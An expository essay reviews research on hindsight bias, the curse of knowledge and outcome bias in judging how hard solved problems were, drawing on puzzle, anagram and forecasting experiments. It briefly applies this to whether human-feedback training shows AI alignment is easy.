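# Judging how hard a problem was after it has been solved, and what solved alignment problems show

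## What it means to ask how hard a solved problem was

People often have to judge how hard a problem was after someone has solved it. Patent examiners do it when they ask whether an invention was obvious, and research funders do it when they use a field's past successes to guess how soon its open problems will be solved. By then they usually know the solution, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who know an answer tend to overrate how obvious it was beforehand.

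Two people can agree on every fact about a solved problem and its history but disagree about how hard it was, because they use "hard" to refer to different facts. For example, one engineer might say that a problem her field solved last year was always easy, since the solution fits on a page and a student can follow it in an afternoon. She expects the open problems to be easy too. Her colleague says it was hard, since good people tried for ten years and failed, and he expects the next problem to take as long. Until they settle which facts "hard" refers to, neither has grounds for a conclusion about the open problems.

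### Three meanings of "hard"

The question can be about *expected difficulty*, meaning how hard the problem looked to informed people before anyone solved it, given the methods they had. It can be about *search effort*, the work people spent finding the solution, including failed attempts. Or it can be about *difficulty once solved*, which is how hard the solution is to understand, check or repeat. The engineer with the one-page solution is talking about difficulty once solved, while her colleague is talking about search effort.

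Neither has mentioned expected difficulty, although it is the measure that applies best to open problems. Nobody can say how long the solution to an open problem will be or how much effort the whole search will take, only how hard the problem looks now. The fair comparison is therefore between that and how hard the solved problem looked at the same stage.

A puzzle that psychologists have studied since 1930 shows how much the three can differ. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the task is to draw four straight lines that pass through all nine without lifting the pen or retracing a line. It looks easy. Kershaw and Ohlsson point out in *Training for Insight* that there are only a few possible solutions to try, and the instructions contain everything a solver needs. People generally expect to do much better on puzzles of this kind than they do.

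In most experiments, fewer than 5% of people find the answer within ten minutes, according to Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*. At a rate of 5%, it takes on average twenty people, working for up to ten minutes each, to produce one solution. That is about three hours of work to find an answer that can be drawn with four strokes of a pen. The failed attempts belong in that count because nobody knew beforehand which attempt would succeed. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a seal lost its flexibility in the cold. Without hindsight, preventing the disaster meant attending to every warning sign that looked as serious as the seal problem at the time, not just fixing the seal.

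Anyone can check the solution to the nine-dot puzzle in seconds. The first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to one space past the last dot. The second runs diagonally down through the middle dot of the right column and the middle dot of the bottom row, ending one space below the left column. The third goes straight up the left column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the bottom right dot.

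Solving the puzzle again later is less simple. Ormerod and a different group of colleagues once asked 40 people who said they had solved it before to do so again, and 16 of them failed in two attempts of thirty seconds. Thirteen of the 16 drew lines outside the square, so they apparently remembered the trick but still could not use it. Telling newcomers that they may draw outside the square also does little to help. Solvers therefore need more than that hint, although someone looking at the finished drawing would probably think it was all they had lacked.

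### Difficulty at what date, with what methods, for whom

Even the success rate is not a fixed property of the puzzle. Kershaw and Ohlsson gave 30 undergraduates a dozen short exercises in crossing lines and in turning at points where there is no dot. On a variant of the puzzle, 63% of them then succeeded within four minutes, against 37% of a group without the exercises. Among the trained students who had got at least half of the exercises right, 17 of 19 solved the variant; among the rest, two of 11 did. (Some of that gap may only mean that people who are good at such puzzles did well at both stages.)

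Ormerod and colleagues found something similar with the original problem. Without preparation, 12% of people solved it, compared with 42% of those who had first worked on a three-line version and seen its answer.

Each kind of difficulty is relative to a group of solvers, the methods they have, and a date, since methods spread and a trick that was once rare may later be taught to everyone. The claim that the nine-dot puzzle is easy can't be checked because it doesn't specify who is solving it or under what conditions. An experimenter can test the claim that most undergraduates will solve it within ten minutes, without practice or hints, and that claim is false. Similarly, "That problem was never hard" might mean that specialists in 2010 expected to solve it within a year using the tools of 2010, or that a graduate student today can reproduce the result in a week. Either statement can be true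 without the other, so the claim can't be tested until the speaker says which one is meant.

### Hindsight bias, the curse of knowledge and outcome bias

Three known errors distort such judgments. The first is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning what happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances at 60% in August 2008 and, after the election, believes they were at least 80% at the time. They distinguish three levels of the bias: misremembering one's earlier judgment, believing that the outcome had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Someone looking back at a solved problem may therefore say "I always thought it was easy", "somebody was bound to crack it" or "I could have done that". These mistakes need different remedies, because an old email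 can correct a false memory but isn't evidence about whether somebody was bound to solve the problem.

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff began in the 1970s, concern historical and political events, but the bias also affects judgments of difficulty. Ash and Wiley (2008), in *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving*, showed students eight problems and asked them to mark on a 7.3-centimetre line how likely they were to solve each one in three minutes. The students then tried the problems, and the experimenters explained the solutions. A week later the students tried to reproduce their original marks. When they had failed to solve a puzzle whose natural reading is misleading, like the nine-dot puzzle, their new marks were on average 0.66 centimetres closer to "very likely" than the originals.

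In a second experiment, the students never saw the solutions, and the puzzles they had failed looked harder in retrospect, by 0.60 centimetres. The samples were small (25 and 30 students in the analysis) and the comparison is between two separate experiments, but the reversal suggests that seeing the answer, and not just the passing of a week, made the failed puzzles look easier in retrospect. For ordinary mathematical problems that the students had failed, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

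The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone without that knowledge would think or manage. The term comes from economics, where Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied people who had to predict the forecasts of others less informed than themselves. Ideally, the better informed would ignore their extra information for this purpose. The paper models what they do instead as a weighted average:

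predicted forecast = *w* × (informed forecast) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed forecast)

*w* is 0 if the informed person has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and 1 if they assume that everyone else knows it too. Suppose specialists once gave a 20% chance that their field would solve a problem within five years, and it did. Someone who knows the problem was solved in that time, and guesses that the specialists said 60%, has a *w* of one half, because 60% is midway between the 20% forecast and the 100% that corresponds to what happened.

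*Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision maker knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students that a physician had chosen a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man, and that 8% of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both cases, so a changed view of the odds should not explain the gap. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the same effect.

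Researchers differ in how they use the terms "hindsight bias" and "curse of knowledge". Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, treat the two as nearly the same thing, covering both other people's views and one's own earlier ones. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, list outcome bias and the curse of knowledge among the "aliases" of hindsight bias, but note that some authors keep them apart. In all three, people find it hard to ignore privileged information when they try to reason from a naive point of view.

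These distinctions matter for judging difficulty because each bias distorts a different judgment. Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely a solution was, the curse of knowledge distorts beliefs about what people without the solution could see, and outcome bias distorts evaluations of those people. For example, a researcher who warned that a problem would take decades may have reasoned well from the evidence available then, even if the problem was solved within a year.

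### The case of AI alignment

Such judgments matter a great deal in AI alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when its work is too long, too fast or too specialised for anyone to check. Those cases account for much of the difficulty, since developers can correct the mistakes they see.

The most familiar partial success is training on human feedback. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which makes it good at continuing text but not at following instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions. They usually then train it on good answers written by people. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the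 reward model, which gives every answer a score. In a common formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behavior. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

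The procedure rewards what people approve of. Raters cannot mark down errors they miss, so the procedure is weakest where nobody can check the work.

Models trained in this way follow most everyday requests, and researchers disagree over whether that shows that alignment is easy. The answer affects how much companies should spend on safety research, how fast they can responsibly build more capable systems, and what governments should require of them. Ordinary engineering may be enough if the problem is easy, but if it is hard, the success so far could lead people to trust systems that will fail where the failure is hardest to notice. Nobody can tell by glancing at a finished system that alignment has been solved, as they can with the nine dots puzzle.

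### The order of the task

A reader who wants to learn from a solved problem should first specify which meaning of difficulty they are asking about, at what date, with which methods, and for which solvers. Doing this first keeps them from picking whichever meaning suits a conclusion they have already reached. They should then consider how their judgment is likely to be distorted. People who know the solution usually underestimate the difficulty, though the students who failed and never saw an answer show that people can also overestimate it.

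The third step is to recover how hard people thought the problem was before it was solved, preferably from something they wrote at the time, since their memories will have changed. The current estimate can't be corrected until there is an earlier view to compare it with. The corrected estimate need not match the earlier view, which may have been wrong. Newcomers to the nine-dot puzzle underestimate how hard it is, and specialists in some field may have overestimated how hard a problem was. The earlier view establishes how hard the problem looked, which is one piece of evidence about how hard it was.

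The last step is to draw inferences about unsolved problems, and here knowledge of the outcome can be used again. Roese and Vohs say that people should use what they learn from an outcome to guide their present and future choices, but make an error when they use it to judge what others could have known in the past. How much people can learn from an outcome depends on what it is a sample of. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each draw is evidence about the share of red cards in that deck but not in a different one. Before counting a solved problem as evidence about an open one, a reader needs some reason to think that the two are alike.

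## How much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments

In the classic experiments on hindsight bias, people who had learned an outcome rated it about ten percentage points more likely than people who had not. That figure is an average, and under some conditions the bias disappears or reverses.

### Remembered predictions about Nixon's trips

US President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) used the trips to test how well people remember their own predictions. Before a trip, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Two weeks later for some students and three to six months later for others, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them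 to fill in the questionnaire again with the numbers they had originally given. If they had forgotten a number, they were to give the one they would have chosen just before the trip. Finally, the students marked which outcomes they thought had happened.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% among students who answered after two weeks and 84% among those who answered after the longer gap. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given, which could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something fails to happen. They also point out that Nixon might have cancelled the trips. That risk lowered the chances of every outcome on the list, but students may have forgotten about it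 once he had gone.

The paper gives two formulas for the typical remembered probability, where *x* is the percentage a student originally gave:

event believed to have happened: 54 + 0.37*x*

event believed not to have happened: 7 + 0.63*x*

A student who had said 60% would typically remember 76% in the first case and 45% in the second. The gap between those two figures probably overstates the bias. Students had generally rated the events that happened as likely, so a student who forgot an unusually low answer and worked out a new one would probably give a higher number even without knowing how the trip had ended. A comparison group that didn't know the outcome would have separated this effect from the bias, but the study had none.

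The false memories also removed most of the surprises. Judged by what the students believed had happened, their original predictions were fairly accurate except at the low end, where 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance happened, as did 10% of those they had called impossible. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth argue that people who forget their surprises have little reason to change how they predict.

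Some students who had made no predictions before the trips also estimated what they would have predicted. About two-thirds of them gave higher numbers than the typical real prediction for events they believed had happened. Having made a prediction therefore did little to prevent such overestimates when people had to rely on memory.

### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments that do not depend on memory. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage on that war gave clues favoring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders knew only how to fight in the plains.

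One group of students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added at the end giving the outcome of the war. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four had false information. They also estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage. Each group had about twenty students.

| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read this ending |
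|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group gave the ending it was told a higher probability than the students who were told no ending did. Since this happened with the false endings too, the students can't simply have recognised the truth. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, being told an ending raised the probability people gave it, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

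The odds of a British victory rose from about two to one against to four to three in favour, a factor of 2.6. The average factor over all 24 comparisons was close to 2, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely. But only about 2% of the students who had read an ending gave that ending a probability of 100%. Most people who know an outcome still accept that things could have gone differently, but they underestimate how uncertain it had been.

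The ending also changed which clues looked important. The passage mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed that the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on average, against 4.28 among students who were given no ending and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Someone who reads a field's old papers knowing which idea eventually worked may likewise find that the pointers to it stand out.

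The first experiment doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. A British victory is some evidence that the British had been stronger than the passage suggested, so it can be reasonable to raise the estimate. Fischhoff accepts this, and his other two experiments avoid the problem by asking what someone who had not read the ending would say, which is a question with a right answer.

In the second experiment, 80 students read the passages with endings and had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not known it, and the difference from the original 10.8 was small enough to be chance. The instruction failed badly in three of the four cases. It did seem to work for the Gurkha war, where the average shift was only about one point, but Fischhoff could think of no reason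 for this except sampling error.

In the third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcomes, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it, on average, than those who had not. This effect, called the curse of knowledge, was about as strong as the students' error about themselves. Their guesses also resembled the answers that earlier students had given for themselves, so they had probably consulted their own opinions and assumed that others shared them.

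### Two ways to measure the bias

This research uses two standard designs. In the *memory design*, modeled on the Nixon study, people make a judgment, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they said. In the *hypothetical design*, modeled on the Gurkha experiments, one group judges without knowing the outcome, and another group is told the outcome but tries to judge as if they didn't know it.

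The memory design compares the estimate each person remembers with the one they recorded, so it can identify who was wrong and by how much. But it only works for people who made a judgment beforehand, and it mixes the effect of the outcome with ordinary forgetting. A person who remembers the old number exactly will show no bias, whatever they now believe about the event. The hypothetical design needs no earlier judgment, but it compares group averages, so it can't establish that any particular person is biased. Most people who look back at a solved problem never wrote down an estimate, so they are like the second group in the hypothetical design.

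*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) combined the two designs in one experiment with 90 people. Participants read short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as a chemical making a hurricane stronger or weaker. Those who did not know the outcome rated the actual one 49.8% likely on average. Those who knew it but were trying to ignore it rated it 58.9% likely. When the experimenters then revealed the outcome to the first group, its average rose to 62.8%.

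The new part of the experiment reversed the order, so people saw the scenario first with the outcome and then without it. Their average fell to 49.2%, as if they had never known the outcome. Salmen and colleagues conclude that outcome knowledge does not irreversibly change people's view of an event, contrary to what the main memory theories assume. In their account, people take an outcome on the page as a sign that the experimenter considers it relevant.

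That challenges the idea that people cannot set an outcome aside, but the evidence has a weakness. The participants had read an explanation of hindsight bias at the start, and there were only two possible outcomes, so anyone who wanted to look unbiased could answer 50%. An average of 49% may mean that they recovered their earlier uncertainty, or only that they knew which answer would make them look uncertain. The correction also depended on what people had said last, since their answers two weeks later resembled their most recent ones, whether or not those were biased.

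### How large the effect is across studies

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher estimate, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They called the effect small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. In the experiment by Salmen and colleagues, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations corresponded to nine percentage points.

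Suppose one person who knows the outcome and one who does not are chosen at random. Without bias, the person who knows would give the higher estimate half the time. With a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, that happens about 61 times in 100, if the answers follow a bell curve. The correlation in the older review corresponds to about 60 times in 100, so the two reviews agree closely.

An effect like this is easy to miss in one person, because people's estimates differ for many other reasons. It matters more when a whole field looks back, because everyone knows the outcome and they tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their opinions would not remove the bias.

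Both reviews found larger effects with almanac questions, such as how many letters the Arabic alphabet has, than with other material. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. The older review linked expertise with less bias. But Roese and Vohs note that the newer one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation, so specialists can't assume they are exempt from the bias.

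Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, reports very close replications of two classic studies. Its replication of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt, from 2024.

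It is unclear why the same experiment gave results as far apart as 0.60 and 0.12. The pooled evidence is too extensive for two failures to overturn, but they are a reason not to subtract a fixed ten points from every hindsight judgment. The right correction might range from almost nothing to more than twenty points, depending on the case.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. The first is memory distortion, as when the students in the Nixon study misremembered what they had said. The second is inevitability, as when the students in the Gurkha experiments overrated how likely an outcome had been. The third is foreseeability, the belief that one foresaw the outcome or could have.

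Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured all three in the same people. They played recordings of 16 everyday situations, about matters such as health, family or travel, to 46 adults aged 18 to 30 and 45 aged 64 to 90. The participants imagined themselves in each situation and rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how well or badly they expected it to turn out, whether they knew how it would end, and whether the ending was already determined. They then heard the situations again, half with a good ending and half with a bad one. After each, they tried to recall what they had expected and answered the other two questions again, now worded in the past tense.

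| Component | Average change once people knew the ending | Difference between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | +7.2 (recalled expectations moved towards the ending) | Larger in older adults |
| Foreseeability | −12.6 | None found |
| Inevitability | −8.5 | None found |

The participants remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been, which is ordinary hindsight bias. But they also rated the endings as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. If a single process produced all three judgments, they should have shifted in the same direction, and age should have affected all of them. Older adults who recalled the situations less well also showed more memory distortion, but recall was unrelated to the ratings of foreseeability and inevitability.

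Other experiments support this. Groß and Bayen report that outcomes seem more inevitable when people have a meaningful explanation for them, and that people who imagined losing money on a risky stock rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Researchers still disagree about how separate the components are. Groß and Bayen treat them as independent, but Roese and Vohs think that people who believe an outcome was foreseeable usually also believe it was inevitable. In 2012 they described the evidence as sparse.

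Some of the drop in foreseeability ratings may be justified, so the negative numbers don't show that people underrated how predictable the endings were. Before the ending, participants rated statements such as "I know how the situation will turn out". They were fairly optimistic, with an average expectation of 69 out of 100, but half of the situations then ended badly. Someone who had agreed with the statement and turned out to be wrong should agree less with "I knew how the situation would turn out". Fischhoff's experiments instead asked people to judge the probability of one named outcome.

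### When the bias shrinks or reverses

A surprising outcome can increase or reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that it increases the bias if people find an explanation for the outcome. If they find none, they stay surprised, and the outcome can still seem unlikely. Groß and Bayen gave their participants no explanations for the endings, and they think this is probably why the endings came to seem less inevitable.

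The solution to a research problem usually explains why it works, so ordinary hindsight bias is more likely than the reverse, even for a result that surprised everyone when it appeared. A method that works for reasons nobody understands could be an exception.

The other main influence is self-protection. People who might be to blame for a bad outcome have a motive to say that nobody could have seen it coming. In one study described by Groß and Bayen, manufacturing workers who lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than either colleagues who kept theirs or other members of the community. In Groß and Bayen's own experiment, judgments of foreseeability and inevitability both fell further after bad endings than after good ones, although they note that optimism could explain this as well as self-protection could.

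Bad outcomes do not always have this effect. Roese and Vohs report that Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu in the 1999 election showed more hindsight bias after his defeat than those who had opposed him. One explanation is that voters have little control over an election, so they lose nothing by claiming they knew how it would end, and may even feel well informed. A person who made the same claim about their own failed decision would have to explain why they ignored what they knew. Another possibility is that disappointment makes an outcome seem more inevitable ("it was bound to happen") but less foreseeable, so the result depends on which judgment researchers measure.

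Mood may also affect hindsight bias. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people with more symptoms of depression judged bad outcomes, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable and more inevitable in hindsight.

The same motives could affect how researchers describe a solved problem. Those who spent years on it without success have a reason to say the solution was unforeseeable, while observers with nothing at stake can say they always expected it. If the two groups disagree about how hard the problem was, their different stakes may explain part of the disagreement.

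### From events and facts to research problems

Most of this evidence concerns events and facts, which differ from research problems. Fischhoff's students chose among four outcomes he had listed. Nobody can list the solution to a research problem before it is solved, and finding it is most of the work. The students also spent less than half an hour on events he had chosen because they were unfamiliar, while specialists may have known a problem for years.

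The findings apply most directly to questions about difficulty that are phrased as forecasts, such as "What chance would specialists in 2010 have given of a solution by 2015?" Like the questions about Nixon's trips, this one is about the probability of an event. Estimating search effort, such as how many years of work a solution should have taken, is a different kind of judgment, and the bias in it could be larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

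Some experiments come closer to the experience of solving a problem. *On Being Wise after the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes studies in which people watched a blurred picture become clear. Those who already knew what it showed thought that they, or other people, would have recognised it earlier than anyone did. The review also mentions a similar error in judging when the answer to an anagram or a puzzle becomes obvious.

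## Why a problem looks easier once its solution is known

Anagrams suit research on judged difficulty because a single word solves them, and an experimenter can easily show or hide that word. In *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"), Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001) compared people who saw the solutions to some anagrams with people who had worked on the anagrams themselves. The first group rated the anagrams as easier. In another comparison, everyone saw the solutions, but only some people had also worked on the anagrams. Those who had only seen the solutions rated the anagrams as easier.

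*Perspective-taking and hindsight bias* (Hom, 2021) examined whether people make the same mistake when judging for someone else. The analysis covered 183 students, who imagined having ten seconds to solve each of five anagrams. One group saw only the scrambled letters, and three groups also saw the answers. Of those three, one was told to judge the anagrams as if they didn't know the answers, one got no such instruction, and one judged on behalf of Matthew, a student their age whom they had never met. Hom combined ratings of difficulty, obviousness and familiarity into a score from 1 to 7, where a higher score means an easier anagram.

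Students who had not seen the answers gave an average score of 3.47. Among those who had, the average was 4.26 for students told to ignore the answers, 4.12 for students not told to, and 4.08 for students judging for Matthew. The differences between these three scores could be chance, so trying to ignore the answers apparently did not help, and the students expected Matthew to find the anagrams about as easy as they did. Students who had seen the answers also considered their judgments about Matthew more realistic than the other students did.

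The combined score may exaggerate the effect, because someone who hasn't unscrambled a word can hardly say how familiar it is. Hom also asked the students more directly about the chance of solving the anagrams. Their average ratings were 3.85 without the answers and between 4.02 and 4.35 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference became clear only after the students had rated the same anagrams a second time.

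### When people try the problem first

Unlike Hom's students, participants in *How Difficult Was It?* (Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues, 2022) had to try to solve problems, and they saw the answer if they failed. Each problem gave three words, and participants looked for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry", the answer is "bitter" (the problems were in Russian, where people can be bitterly sorry). The analysis covered 120 people, who had a minute for each of 50 problems. They reported whether the answer came with a feeling of sudden insight (an "Aha!" experience) and whether the problem had seemed difficult.

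People solved 52% of the problems, and they called 23% of those difficult. The figure was 63% when they had given a wrong answer and 75% when they had given none, although by then they had seen the solution. So the solution did not erase the impression that failing had made. (The three figures aren't a measure of bias, since people mostly solve the problems that are easier for them.)

When people failed to solve a problem and then saw the answer, they had a feeling of insight in about 60% of cases. Among problems that equally many people had solved, the odds that they called the problem difficult were about half as high when they had this feeling as when they did not. Moroshkina and colleagues see this as an illusion similar to hindsight bias, in which people who could not solve a problem come to feel that they should have. Part of the difference may instead come from participants who did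 not understand the answer. There were probably some, and they would have reported no insight and called the problem difficult.

The researchers detected no link between insight and judged difficulty when people had found the answer themselves. This is weak evidence that no link exists. The researchers calculated that they had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and people called so few solved problems difficult that the share could not have fallen much.

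The yes-or-no question came only at the end, so it could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024), 160 people rated the difficulty of rebuses before and after learning the solution. Rebuses are puzzles in which the way a word is printed stands for part of a phrase. For example, the word for "knowledge" with a space in the middle stands for "a gap in knowledge". After five seconds, people rated the puzzle from 1 (not difficult at all) to 7 (very difficult). They had 25 seconds to solve it, and they rated it again once they had found or seen the solution.

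| What happened | Average difficulty after five seconds | Average difficulty once people had the solution |
|---|---|---|
| They solved the puzzle | 3.45 | 2.80 |
| They gave a wrong answer and then saw the solution | 4.63 | 4.70 |
| They gave no answer and then saw the solution | 5.54 | 5.55 |

Only the puzzles that people solved themselves looked easier afterwards, and the drop was larger when the solution came with a strong feeling of insight. It was roughly one point larger on the scale for the strongest feeling than for the weakest. The earlier experiment had failed to find this link. Among people who gave no answer, the link was tiny. Those with the weakest feeling of insight rated the puzzle about 0.2 points harder than before, and those with the strongest rated it about 0.1 points easier. Among people who had given a wrong answer, insight made no detectable difference.

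Seeing a solution may have affected the people who failed, even though their average ratings stayed flat. Failing is a good reason to rate a puzzle as harder than it first looked, so their ratings should have gone up. Ash and Wiley's students did remember failed puzzles as harder when they never saw the solutions, and as easier when they did. Here, the effects of failing and of seeing the solution may have cancelled out. The experiment could not test this because it had no group who failed and rated the puzzles again without seeing the solutions.

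Bias also doesn't explain all of the drop among successful solvers. Someone who expected to struggle but found the answer in seven seconds has learned that the puzzle was easy, at least for them. They have learned less about how easy it is for others, and nothing about how hard it looked beforehand.

### Mistaking the ease of the answer for the ease of the problem

The usual explanation for these results is *processing fluency*, the felt ease of taking something in. People use this feeling to judge many things, including whether a statement is true and whether they will be able to solve a problem. According to Moroshkina and colleagues, a puzzle feels incoherent at first because its parts do not fit together. The solution makes them fit, and the person feels a sudden increase in ease, which they attribute to the problem rather than to having the answer.

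Working back from a solution to the problem is often much easier than finding the solution. Someone looking for one word that goes with "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry" might think of milk or cake for the first, lies for the second and an apology for the third, and has to reject these one at a time. Someone who starts from "bitter" can see at once that it goes with all three. Moroshkina and colleagues suggest that problems look misleadingly easy when working backward is easier. They have not tested this, but note that researchers could do so with data on how strongly words are associated.

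Someone who reads a solution starts from the answer. They can check that every step works, but they don't encounter the dead ends that took up most of the solver's time, so they mistake the effort of following the solution for the effort of finding it.

Kelley and Jacoby (1996) had participants read some of the solution words before working on a set of anagrams. Participants solved those anagrams faster and also judged that other people would find them easier. The anagrams were no easier for anyone who had not read the words, so the participants had mistaken the help they got from reading them for a property of the anagrams.

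Judging a problem's difficulty by one's own experience is often sensible, since a question that one student finds hard is usually hard for others too. But it misleads when something, such as knowing the solution, has made the problem easier only for the person judging it.

### Losing track of what other people find hard

Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, point out that people can misjudge difficulty in two ways. They can think that everything is easier than it is, or they can lose the ability to tell which items are harder than others. A teacher who overestimates every pupil's score by ten points has made the first mistake but could still know which topics need the most time.

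In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what share of other students would know each answer without having studied it. They went through the set three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions, so the researchers knew the true shares.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
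| Their average estimate for untrained students (true figure: 44%) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between their estimates and the true shares | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, they overestimated other people more, and they also got slightly worse at ranking the questions by difficulty.

Tullis and Feder conclude that the students' ranking of the questions got worse because they had lost a good source of information about others and had nothing to replace it with. They measured how closely each student's estimates followed two cues, whether the student had got the question right and how long that had taken, and how well these cues predicted what untrained students knew. The cues became much less informative over the three rounds. In round one, not knowing an answer meant that the question was probably hard. By round three the students knew nearly all the answers,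 so knowing one indicated very little. The students also relied on the cues less, and their reliance fell even faster than the cues' value did. If they had simply failed to set their own knowledge aside, they should have relied on it too much as they learned.

Their last experiment, with about 350 students, tested this by making people's own knowledge less prominent. Some students answered each question just before estimating how others would do on it, and some made all their estimates before answering any questions. The second group relied less on their own knowledge (a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.55), but they ranked the questions no better. If relying too much on one's own knowledge were the main cause, their rankings should have improved.

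This test is not conclusive. The reduction was modest, and even the second group gave their own experience more weight than the 0.35 it deserved. Another experiment fits the explanation poorly. Students never saw the answers to half of the questions, so their own experience with those questions should have been as good a guide at the end as at the beginning, but they still got worse at ranking them. Tullis and Feder attribute this to random noise in repeated judgments.

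In the same experiment, the students ranked questions by difficulty more accurately when they saw the answers, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question. Similarly, if the solution to a research problem depends on a technique that hardly anyone knew at the time, that is a reason to think the problem was hard.

The lost-cue account concerns how people rank problems by difficulty. Tullis and Feder say their data can't settle why people overestimate others in general, and fluency may still explain that. Both explanations may therefore be right, but about different mistakes. A person who knows that solved problems tend to look too easy can raise all their estimates of difficulty, but this won't help them work out which of a field's problems were the hardest.

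### Predicting how other people will do

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports an experiment in which people predicted how long a puzzle would take, whereas the experiments described so far relied on ratings or trivia. Fourteen students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that requires an insight. Six solved it, and the average time was 422 seconds, counting each failure as 600. Another 99 students saw a puzzle and predicted how long one of the solvers would take. The average prediction was 216 seconds among those who knew the solution and 281 among those who didn't.

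Students who did not know the solution predicted times that were 141 seconds too low, and knowing it added 65 seconds to the error. About two-thirds of the informed students' error therefore had nothing to do with knowing the solution. Some of that two-thirds may come from the payment rule. Students earned a cent for each second they predicted, and nothing if the solver finished sooner, which could have led them to predict low. The rule was the same for both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

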